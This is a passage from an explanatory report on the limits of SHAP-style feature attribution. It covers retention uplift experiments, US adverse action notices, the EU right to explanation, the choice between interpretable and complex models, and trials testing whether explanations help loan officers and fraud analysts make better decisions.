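$$200\,\bigl[P(\text{leaves}\mid x,\text{no offer})-P(\text{leaves}\mid x,\text{offer})\bigr]-10.$$

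The offer is profitable when the uplift is above 5 percentage points, whatever the risk. An ordinary customer-loss model estimates only the first probability in the bracket, and SHAP divides that estimate among the features. Even a perfect explanation of A's 70 per cent therefore provides no information about the 68 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the offer costs 10 even if the customer leaves. If the offer is instead a discount that only customers who stay can use, A becomes slightly profitable, with a gain of 0.80, and B's gain rises to 22.50. B still ranks above A, but the decision about A changes.

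High-risk customers may be so unhappy that no discount would keep them, while many of the customers a company contacts would have stayed anyway. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues cite a prediction contest in which about 2 per cent of customers left. The tenth of customers that the models rated riskiest were on average about twice as likely to leave as the others, so about 96 per cent of them would still have stayed. Contacting such customers can waste money, and it can also prompt inattentive ones to leave. *Targeting customers under response-dependent costs* (2020) notes that a popular formula for campaign profit leaves out this second possibility.

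### Field experiments on customer retention

Calling customers to recommend a more economical plan has backfired. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports an experiment with 64,147 customers of a South American mobile operator, all of whom would have saved money on a plan with more prepaid credit. The operator phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, to recommend such a plan and offer $15 of extra credit a month for three months. It did not call the other 10,058. Over the next three months, 10.0 per cent of the phoned group left the operator, compared with 6.4 per cent of the control group.

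That difference is about 1,950 extra departures, while only 828 customers accepted the offer. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher suggest that the call broke people's habit of staying on the same plan, so some looked at competitors too, and that it drew attention to how much they had been overspending. Their data supported both explanations. The experiment shows that a retention effort can drive customers away, but it doesn't test targeting by predicted risk, because the operator selected customers by their spending and time with the company.

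Ascarza (2018) examined that question in two further experiments, reported in *Retention Futility*. A mobile operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up, and a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal notices. Both chose recipients at random. Ascarza used random forests to estimate how the effect of each offer varied with customers' characteristics and past behaviour. Targeting customers by this estimated response instead of by their risk of leaving lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*. In some instances, targeting the customers most likely to leave increased departures.

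These figures come from simulations on the experimental data, not from companies running the two targeting rules side by side, as Grewal (2019) makes clear in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*. The simulations are credible because the offer was assigned at random, so the customers each rule would have picked include some who received it and some who didn't. But the simulations leave out anything that would change in a full campaign, such as competitors' reactions.

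Estimates of the gains from uplift targeting can be implausibly large. *Segment Discovery* (2024) describes a company that used a retention score, where a low score meant a high risk of leaving, to decide who got a message about additional services. In a randomised experiment, customers with scores above 0.6 hardly responded, and those with low scores tended to respond badly. The paper's uplift policy messaged only 6.5 per cent of customers and raised retention by an estimated 3.9 per cent compared with messaging nobody. If half of all customers would normally stay, the messages would have had to raise recipients' chance of staying by about 30 percentage points on average.

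The paper's comparisons also imply that the old policy of messaging low scorers did 1.5 per cent better than messaging nobody, which is hard to reconcile with those customers' bad response to the messages. One likely reason is that the team chose the policy with the best estimated result, which favours estimates that are high by chance. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, suggests that high-risk customers may have found the messages intrusive. That is plausible, but the size of the reported gain is not convincing.

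Contacting the customers most at risk can reduce the number who leave. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* describes an experiment in which a telecommunications provider randomly chose which likely leavers to put on a call list. Being on the list reduced their rate of leaving by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2 per cent. If a customer is worth 200, the calls would pay only if they cost less than 3.80 per person listed. Risk and uplift may be correlated for one offer and not for another, so a company has to measure the uplift of the offer it plans to make.

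### When attribution scores are enough

Attribution works much better when the goal is to fix the model or its data. A developer only needs to know where to look for a fault, not what makes customers leave, and can then confirm the fault by other means.

Suppose the highest score in a customer-loss model goes to a column called "final invoice sent". The company sends that invoice after a customer cancels, so the column leaks the outcome. The model looks excellent on past data but fails on current customers, whose final invoices don't exist yet. The developer checks when staff fill in the column, removes it and retrains the model. The developer would do the same if the column's score were 0.30 instead of 0.40, or if another explainer ranked it second.

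Data errors are similar. If a customer has a strangely high score for time since login, their record may show a last login of 1 January 1970, a date that software often records when the real one is missing. A suspicious feature, such as postcode in the earlier loan example, also needs a separate check.

A high score can help find a fault in a model only if someone investigates it, and the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed often didn't. The absence of high scores doesn't show that a model has no faults. If leaked information is spread over ten correlated columns, each may get a modest score, and an error in a column that the model ignores won't show up in the scores at all.

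### Data and failure modes of the alternatives

When the action concerns a customer or applicant instead of the model, the right method depends on the question and the data the organisation has.

| Method | Question | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | What change to the inputs would alter the decision? | The decision system, one case, and limits on what may change | Suggests impossible cases, or misses a smaller change |
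| Recourse | What can this person do to get a different decision? | The same, plus the cost and side effects of each action | Costs are wrong for this person, or the model changes first |
| Causal model | What would happen if someone changed this feature? | Assumptions about what causes what, and data on common causes | An unrecorded common cause biases the answer |
| Uplift model | Whom would this action help most? | Outcomes for similar people with and without the action, preferably assigned at random | Estimates are noisy, or no longer apply to a new offer |
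| Randomised trial | Did this action work? | A control group, enough people and enough time | Misses small or delayed effects, or averages away harm to some people |

The causal model is the only way to learn about an action that nobody has tried in an experiment. In the broadband example, a company that records faults can look separately at customers with and without a fault. Whether they call a lot or not, 40 per cent of customers with a fault leave, as do 10 per cent of those without one, so the apparent effect of calls disappears. Without fault records, the company can't make this comparison, and data on another million customers would make its estimate of the effect more precise without correcting it.

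Uplift models need data on similar customers who did and didn't get an offer, which ordinary campaigns don't usually produce. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives the example of a company that makes its offer only to the 5 per cent of subscribers most likely to leave. The company learns nothing about how the other 95 per cent would respond. If everyone in the top 5 per cent gets the offer, it also can't tell how many of them would have stayed without it. The paper's solution was to add random noise to the risk scores before choosing whom to treat. Riskier subscribers were still more likely to get the offer, but everyone had some chance of getting it and some chance of not.

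Nobody can observe one person's uplift, because each person either gets the offer or doesn't. To check an uplift model, an organisation can sort a fresh group of randomly assigned customers by predicted uplift, split them into bands, and compare departure rates with and without the offer in each band. If the offer doesn't reduce departures more in the top band than in the bottom one, the model's ranking is useless, even if a SHAP chart of the model looks convincing.

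A trial needs far more people to detect a small effect than a large one. A company needs about 150 customers like B in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 25 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It needs about 8,400 customers like A in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 68 per cent. At the values above, an effect as small as A's wouldn't pay for the offer, so the company could run a smaller trial designed to detect the break-even uplift of 5 points.

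Measuring a campaign's full effect takes time, because a discount may keep customers for three months but teach them to expect another, or to threaten to leave so that they get one. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues recommend comparing customers with a random control group and also tracking their retention and profitability after the campaign ends. A company can do both if it keeps withholding the offer from a small random group, and each campaign then gives it new data for its uplift model.

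## Giving applicants reasons for a refused loan

A US lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant its main reasons, even if the applicant can't do anything about them. When Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, it wanted people to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Lenders gave such reasons long before SHAP existed, and some now use attribution scores to choose them.

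### US rules on adverse action notices

Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and its official commentary. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. Closing an account, worsening its terms or declining a request for more credit can also require a notice.

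The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons a lender gives to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see its connection with repaying a loan, as with "age of automobile". But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable without "too short". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that a lender can't just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or didn't meet internal policies.

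Attribution scores alone can't explain some refusals. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the notice must give the bankruptcy as a reason, whatever its SHAP score. If an applicant passes the model but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the model's score falls in a middle range that sends the case to an officer, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review. A lender that ran SHAP on every refusal and copied out the top four features would give some applicants false reasons.

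The CFPB also issued two circulars about complex models, both of which its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the reasons on it were inaccurate or not specific enough. The circulars were advice on applying the rule, which remains in force. The commentary still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

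Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, reports that the new rule ends liability for neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons. Consumer lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center oppose the rule, and the center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a lawsuit in Washington, D.C. that seeks to overturn it.

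### From a score to a notice

To produce a notice, a lender chooses a comparison group and computes how much each feature contributes to the gap between the applicant and that group. It then adds up the contributions of related features, matches each total to a reason code (a standard phrase such as "recent bankruptcies"), and lists the few reasons with the largest totals. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes this process. FinRegLab, a non-profit that tests financial technology, developed the framework with banks convened under a federal banking regulator's programme.

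The comparison group supplies the background data for the attribution. Many SHAP tools use a random sample of the training data by default, but FinRegLab reports that many lenders use approved applicants instead, because the notice has to explain why the applicant wasn't one of them. Regulation B's commentary describes two acceptable comparisons, one with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark and one with all applicants. It also allows any method that produces substantially similar results. Some lenders instead measure how far the applicant's score on each factor fell below the maximum. The advantage of this method is that the reasons stay the same when the pass mark changes.

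This choice can change most of the reasons on a notice. Suppose a lender's model adds up points for seven factors and approves anyone with at least 300, and an applicant has 255. The last three columns show how many points the applicant is below each comparison.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Below those who just passed | Below all applicants | Below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payments | 40 | 10 | 6 | 30 |
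| Share of credit limit in use | 30 | 18 | 12 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 2 | 13 | 55 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| Income | 50 | 3 | 9 | 40 |
| Time in current job | 35 | 1 | 7 | 20 |
| Savings | 30 | 4 | 5 | 28 |
| Total | 255 | 47 | 55 | 223 |

When the applicant is compared with people who barely passed, the four main reasons for the refusal are credit use, missed payments, recent applications and savings. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, they are length of credit history, credit use, income and time in the job. Only credit use is on both lists. In this example, people who barely passed also have short credit histories and modest incomes, so those factors hardly distinguish the applicant from them.

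Both cases use the same model, and the calculation is exact. Because the score is a sum of points, each gap is the factor's marginal Shapley value with the sign reversed, when the comparison group is used as the background data. The commentary accepts both comparisons, so two lenders could apparently comply with the rule and still give this person notices that differ in three of their four reasons. The numbers are invented to make the contrast clear, and real lists may overlap more.

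Acting on either list would not be enough to get the loan. The applicant's total would rise by 41 points to 296, still short of the pass mark, whether they matched the people who just passed on all four reasons in the first list or the average applicant on all four in the second. Two of the reasons in the second list, credit history and time in the job, improve only with time.

### Computing, grouping and wording the reasons

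A lender needs an explainer for a model that doesn't simply add up points. FinRegLab reports that lenders often use integrated gradients for neural networks and, for boosted trees, the version of TreeSHAP with separate background data. Some have begun using Owen values, a form of Shapley value that treats related features as a group. Some companies used to train a linear model to imitate the complex one and then explain the imitation. The framework warns against using such proxy models for notices because they can't accurately measure how much each feature mattered in the original model.

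Without grouping related features, a notice can give the same reason several times. In the framework's example, the four largest contributions (0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15) are all for missed payments on bank and retail cards over 30 and 90 days, so a list of the top four features would mention only missed payments. Four other features contribute 0.1 each. After grouping, missed payments total 0.7, credit utilisation totals 0.2, and unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy have 0.1 each, so the notice covers four different problems.

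How the lender groups features affects what the applicant learns. If the lender merged credit utilisation and unsecured balances into "existing debts", that group would total 0.3 and leave room for another reason. But the applicant would no longer know whether the problem was the amount owed or the share of the credit limit in use. FinRegLab advises against grouping features just because they are correlated. Each feature should almost always belong to only one reason, and the wording should reflect how the model uses that feature.

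Reasons are hardest to word when the risk doesn't rise or fall steadily with a feature. A model may treat people who use very little of their available credit as riskier than moderate users, and people near their limits as riskier still. "Credit use too high" would then be false for someone refused partly because of low use. The lender could write separate codes for high and low use, or give "credit use" without a direction, which Regulation B allows. It could also constrain the model so that predicted risk always rises with credit use, but that might make the predictions less accurate.

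A more detailed reason can help one applicant and mislead another. The reason "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" would help someone who had never missed a mortgage payment to spot an error. Another applicant might read it as advice to pay the mortgage before other debts, although missing payments on those debts would do similar damage. FinRegLab found that lenders rarely test the wording of notices on customers.

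### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

A carefully worded notice is still wrong if the explainer picked the wrong features. FinRegLab worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school to test how well explainers identify the features that matter. They ran proprietary tools from seven companies and several open-source ones on four credit-card underwriting models, ranging from a logistic regression with more than forty features to a neural network with several hundred. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) summarises the results.

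The study judged the tools on three qualities:

- **Fidelity:** whether a tool reliably identified features that mattered to the prediction.
- **Consistency:** whether different tools named the same features for the same model.
- **Usability:** whether the information helped someone do something, such as improve their chances of approval.

The researchers measured fidelity by changing the features a tool had named and recording how far the prediction moved. With the best tools, the prediction moved more than when the researchers changed random features or features closely correlated with the named ones. With the worst, it moved less than when they changed other features, and the predicted risk sometimes moved in an unexpected direction. The best tools generally did well on both simple and complex models, and good and bad tools differed most on the complex ones. Many tools based on SHAP did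 well, but some didn't, possibly because of how they implemented SHAP or sampled the data. No tool was best for every regulatory task.

The high-fidelity tools agreed with one another more than the low-fidelity ones did, but they still named some different features, especially on complex models. One cause was correlation between features. A model might include missed payments over 30, 60 and 90 days, and two tools could pick different ones. The tools agreed much more when the researchers grouped such features into a single "delinquency" category.

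Some of that improvement would happen by chance. Two random lists of four from forty features share 0.4 features on average, while two random lists of four from ten groups share 1.6 groups. Grouping is still useful, because an applicant doesn't need to know which of three nearly identical columns a tool picked. But better agreement after grouping doesn't by itself show that the tools have become more accurate.

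The evidence on usability is less encouraging. Naming four features usually explains less of a prediction from a model with hundreds of inputs than of one from a regression with a few dozen. FinRegLab concludes that machine-learning models could make it harder to advise applicants on how to get approved in future, because the models use many features with complex relationships. The fidelity tests involved changing data and recording predictions, so they can't show whether someone who received the reasons corrected an error or later got a loan. The overview also describes the differences between tools in words and leaves the full measurements to a longer paper, so readers can't easily judge how large the differences were.

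The 2026 framework turns the fidelity test into a check lenders can run on their own notices. For each reason given to a refused applicant, the lender replaces all the features grouped under that reason with the values of an applicant chosen at random from among the best. The model's score should improve, and the reason should move down the list. The lender repeats this with several good applicants and averages the results. It should also test the reasons that were not on the notice to see whether changing any of them would have helped more. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test is not a perfect standard of truth, since one problem can affect several features.

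The test can also make a list of reasons look wrong when it is correct for its own comparison group. Suppose the notice compares the invented applicant with people who just passed, but the replacement values come from someone with the maximum score. Replacing credit history then adds 55 points and replacing income adds 40, each more than any of the four listed reasons. Replacement values should therefore come from the group used to compute the reasons. Copying a whole set of features from a real person preserves the relationships within that set, but can still produce impossible combinations with the applicant's unchanged features.

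### The right to an explanation in the European Union

European data-protection law may require more explanation than a list of factors. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" to which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what that phrase means. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises the ruling, case C-203/22.

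The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law can't make a general rule against access to trade secrets.

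The ruling suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, but the court did not require this. From such an explanation, the invented applicant could learn that full points for credit use and recent applications would have brought the total to 305, enough for approval. A higher income alone would not have been enough, because full points for income would have brought the total only to 295. A list of four reasons shows neither fact. A US-style notice that just names "income" would probably fall short of the European standard, because it identifies the data but not how the lender used it.

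Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, also gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes that credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list. A bank that buys its model from another company has to provide the explanation itself, because the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system.

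Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed many of the Act's other duties. It moved the main requirements for credit-scoring systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027, but did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

It is unclear, though, whether applicants can use the right yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the delayed part of the Act. Another provision exempts high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could use either point to argue that it doesn't yet owe an explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers delayed other provisions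 but not this one. The amendment's explanation of the new dates doesn't address the conflict. Either way, the GDPR right to information about automated decisions already applies.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, calls for EU guidelines to make explanations meaningful and actionable and to link them to enforcement and redress.

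### Explaining a complex model or using a readable one

A lender could avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can read directly, such as a points table or a model that adds up one curve per feature. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation can't match a complex model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. She also argues that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones on well-prepared tables with meaningful columns.

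The argument about imperfect explanations applies most strongly to LIME and proxy models, which approximate the original model. An exact Shapley value is a correct summary, but very different models can produce the same value, as models A and B did earlier. With a readable model, a loan officer can instead look up what happens when a feature changes.

Other evidence favours readable models. In the FinRegLab and Stanford study, a poor choice of tool mattered more with complex models. Kaur and colleagues found that people misread SHAP charts more often than the curves of a readable model.

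The main argument for complex models is that they predict better. FinRegLab gives the example of a recent missed payment, which may indicate much less risk on a card the customer rarely uses than on one they use often. An ordinary logistic regression misses this pattern unless a developer adds it by hand. Refusing someone who would have repaid harms them even if the lender can easily explain the decision. More accurate predictions could help lenders approve creditworthy people whom traditional models assess badly, including some of the roughly one quarter of US adults with little or no traditional credit history.

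The accuracy a lender gains from a complex model depends on which readable model it is compared with. Tree ensembles were slightly more accurate than logistic regression in Thackshanaramana's tests, but other readable models, such as a sum of curves, can capture patterns that a straight line misses. Traditional credit systems are also more complex than they look. FinRegLab points out that lenders often build separate scorecards for different groups of applicants and add policy rules on top, and that machine learning may remove the need for some of those rules.

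Many lenders choose something in between, limiting the depth of the trees, the number of inputs or the direction of each feature's effect. Some then describe the result as "inherently interpretable". These models can still involve complicated mathematics that needs testing, so the label doesn't prove that anyone can read them. Even with a readable model, the lender still has to decide which reasons to give. The invented applicant's model was a table of points, yet changing the comparison group replaced three of the four reasons.

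Both camps have interests in the outcome. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and the investment firm Flourish Ventures funded the 2023 study, and people from Upstart, Capital One and TransUnion commented on the FinRegLab overview. Banks helped to develop the 2026 framework. Companies that sell explanation tools benefit when lenders adopt models that need them, and a model that outsiders can't read is easier to protect from competitors. On the other side, Rudin develops interpretable models. These interests don't show that either side's findings are wrong, but they are a good reason for a lender to test the claims on its own applicants.

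Some banks already do part of this by requiring developers to build a traditional model as a benchmark for the complex one. The benchmark should be the best readable model the team can build, since an old scorecard would be too easy to beat. The lender can then compare the two models' errors on recent loans, which applicants each would approve, and how often the main reasons for refusal change after retraining. If the complex model is barely more accurate, the readable one is the better choice because its reasons don't depend on a separate explainer that could get them wrong.

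## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

A lender can check the reasons on a notice by changing an applicant's data and rerunning the model. But it has to run an experiment with its loan officers to find out whether explanations help them make better decisions.

### Designing the test

Participants should be people who do the job. The cases should be past ones with known outcomes, in the same proportions that staff see at work. The trial compares three conditions.

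| What the reviewer sees | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The case data only | How well people do without the model |
| The data and the model's prediction | Compared with data only, what the prediction adds |
| The data, the prediction and an explanation | Compared with the prediction alone, what the explanation adds |

Without a condition in which officers see the prediction but no explanation, a test can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Suppose officers are right on 70 per cent of cases with the data only, 80 per cent when they also see the prediction, and 78 per cent when they see both the prediction and an explanation. The explanation has lowered accuracy by 2 points, but a company that ran only the first and third conditions would see an 8-point gain and credit some or all of it to the explanation.

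In an early medical test of SHAP, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, with and without a system that showed predictions and SHAP scores together. They did better with the system. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that this is not evidence that the explanations helped, because nobody tested the predictions without them.

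The trial should measure accuracy, time, over-reliance and confidence separately. Accuracy can stay the same while over-reliance gets much worse, as in this invented example of 100 yes/no decisions.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer follows the model when it is right (80 cases) | 72 | 76 |
| Reviewer follows the model when it is wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 14 |
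| Correct decisions | 72 + 10 = 82 | 76 + 6 = 82 |
| Share of wrong predictions followed | 50% | 70% |

The order of the conditions matters too, because people get faster with practice. If every reviewer starts with data only and finishes with explanations, the trial can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice. Mixing the conditions at random solves this, but reviewers may apply what they learned from explained cases to unexplained ones. A company with enough staff can avoid that by assigning each person to only one condition.

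A trial needs about 900 reviews in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, and more if each reviewer contributes many reviews.

### Early experiments with lay people

Two large online experiments showed that explanations can fail to help, or can help only when the model is right. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, but they were no more likely to follow them when that would have helped.

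The participants who saw coefficients were also worse at correcting large mistakes. The model overpriced apartments with odd layouts, such as more bathrooms than bedrooms, and these participants adjusted its predictions less. The difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the odd layout, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from it. This result counts against the argument that people are better at catching a model's errors when they can read the model.

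Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the earlier studies reporting gains from explanations, the model alone had beaten both the unaided people and the people it was helping. The same was true of the anaesthetists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the system, while the model scored 0.81. Anything that makes people follow such a model more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the model.

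So Bansal and colleagues used a model about as accurate as the participants. When judging whether a reviewer liked a beer, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw the words behind the prediction highlighted reached 88 per cent, which was not a significant difference. On the beer reviews and on law-school admission questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the invented example. On book reviews, where the model's mistakes were easier to see, explanations helped even when the model was wrong.

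### Two trials with the same fraud analysts

Results from experiments with paid online participants may not apply to professionals. Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, has taken part in three trials that included professional fraud analysts. In the first, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts approved or declined an online retailer's transactions that the retailer's model was unsure about. The analysts worked first with data only, then with the model's prediction as well, and finally also with the top six features from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a tool for the Saabas method.

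Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the trial with the same three analysts and the same retailer, but made it more like the real job. Half the transactions in the first trial's sample were fraudulent. The second trial used the actual fraud rate of 15 per cent and let analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague. It also had two placebo conditions, in which the explanation listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

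| Condition | First trial: accuracy | First trial: time | Second trial: accuracy | Second trial: time | Second trial: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Prediction | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Prediction and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| Prediction and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
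| Prediction and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| Prediction and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Prediction and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

In the first trial, the prediction seemed to make analysts less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. In the second, the prediction made them more accurate, and explanations did not improve accuracy further. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed analysts down significantly, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

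The first trial provided only weak evidence that explanations improve decisions. Accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher with SHAP than with the prediction alone, but there were so few cases that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 18 points. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it wasn't.

The fraud rate explains part of the contrast. With data only, the analysts in the first trial caught 36 per cent of the frauds and declined 16 per cent of the legitimate transactions. Their accuracy was therefore about 60 per cent, because half the sample was fraud. At a fraud rate of 15 per cent, the same behaviour would give 77 per cent, almost exactly the accuracy in the second trial. SHAP would reach about 80 per cent and move ahead of data only, reversing a headline result. But the prediction-only condition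 would reach just 72 per cent, well below the 82 per cent in the second trial, so something else changed as well. Analysts may have behaved differently when the share of fraud was familiar. Practice or chance may also have contributed, since each trial had three analysts who went through the main stages in a fixed order.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this job anyway. At a fraud rate of 15 per cent, someone who approved everything would be right 85 per cent of the time, which beats every condition in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the share of possible revenue that mistakes cost the retailer. With the values they chose, the formula is

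$$\text{revenue lost}=\frac{0.8\,B+3\,F}{4\,L},$$

where $B$ is the value of the legitimate transactions that analysts blocked, $F$ is the value of the frauds they let through and $L$ is the value of all legitimate transactions. Blocking a good $100 sale costs $80, because the customer may pay another way and will probably come back. Letting through a $100 fraud costs $300. The 4 counts each good sale together with the customer's expected future purchases. On this measure no condition differed significantly from the prediction alone. The prediction had raised accuracy mostly by reducing false alarms, which are the cheaper mistake.

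Showing the prediction saved 28 seconds per case, but fewer escalations would account for about 22 of those seconds. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each escalation as ten extra minutes, and the prediction cut escalations from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent of cases.

Analysts caught 49 per cent of frauds with the prediction alone and 38 to 41 per cent with the three real explanations. The difference was not statistically significant, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the trial could easily have missed a real decline.

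The analysts felt surer with explanations. They were certain of 24 per cent of their decisions with the prediction alone, 27 per cent with SHAP and 36 per cent with LIME. They could also tell good explanations from bad ones, since they rated the placebos much lower for quality of information, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions.

### The 2026 Feedzai study

Both fraud trials left open whether a different kind of Shapley value would have worked better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight kinds with 37 participants, who completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, on maternal health, German credit, home-equity credit, income and real card payments. Each dataset had a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model. The screen showed the model's prediction, the case data, a bar chart of the four leading features and short sentences generated from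 the scores. Each participant saw different versions of the explanation in random order, along with cases that had no explanation. After each case, they chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.58 multiplies the odds by 1.58, which is not the same as making the event 58 per cent more likely. If reviewers would otherwise have felt strongly confident in 50 per cent of cases, the figure rises to 61 per cent (1.58/2.58). If they would have felt strongly confident in 20 per cent, it rises to 28 per cent.

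| How absent features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from the whole range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal, whole rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each column separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
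| Background cases with selected predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The accuracy and confidence ratios compare each version with no explanation, and the clarity ratios compare it with the average version. No version reliably improved accuracy or shortened the slowest reviews. Conditional values raised the odds of higher confidence the most, followed by counterfactual cases and a baseline of averages.

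These results don't rule out a modest effect on accuracy. For conditional values, the 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio for accuracy runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right on 80 per cent of cases without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be between 73 and 85 per cent. The trial also had no data-only condition, so it can't show whether the predictions helped.

The scores on the screen were estimates from neural networks that the researchers had trained to approximate each version of the Shapley value. The estimated top feature matched the one from a long KernelSHAP run in 80 to 90 per cent of cases for six of the versions, but in only 63 per cent for conditional values and 53 per cent for counterfactual cases. So two of the three versions that raised confidence most were also the most likely to put the wrong feature first.

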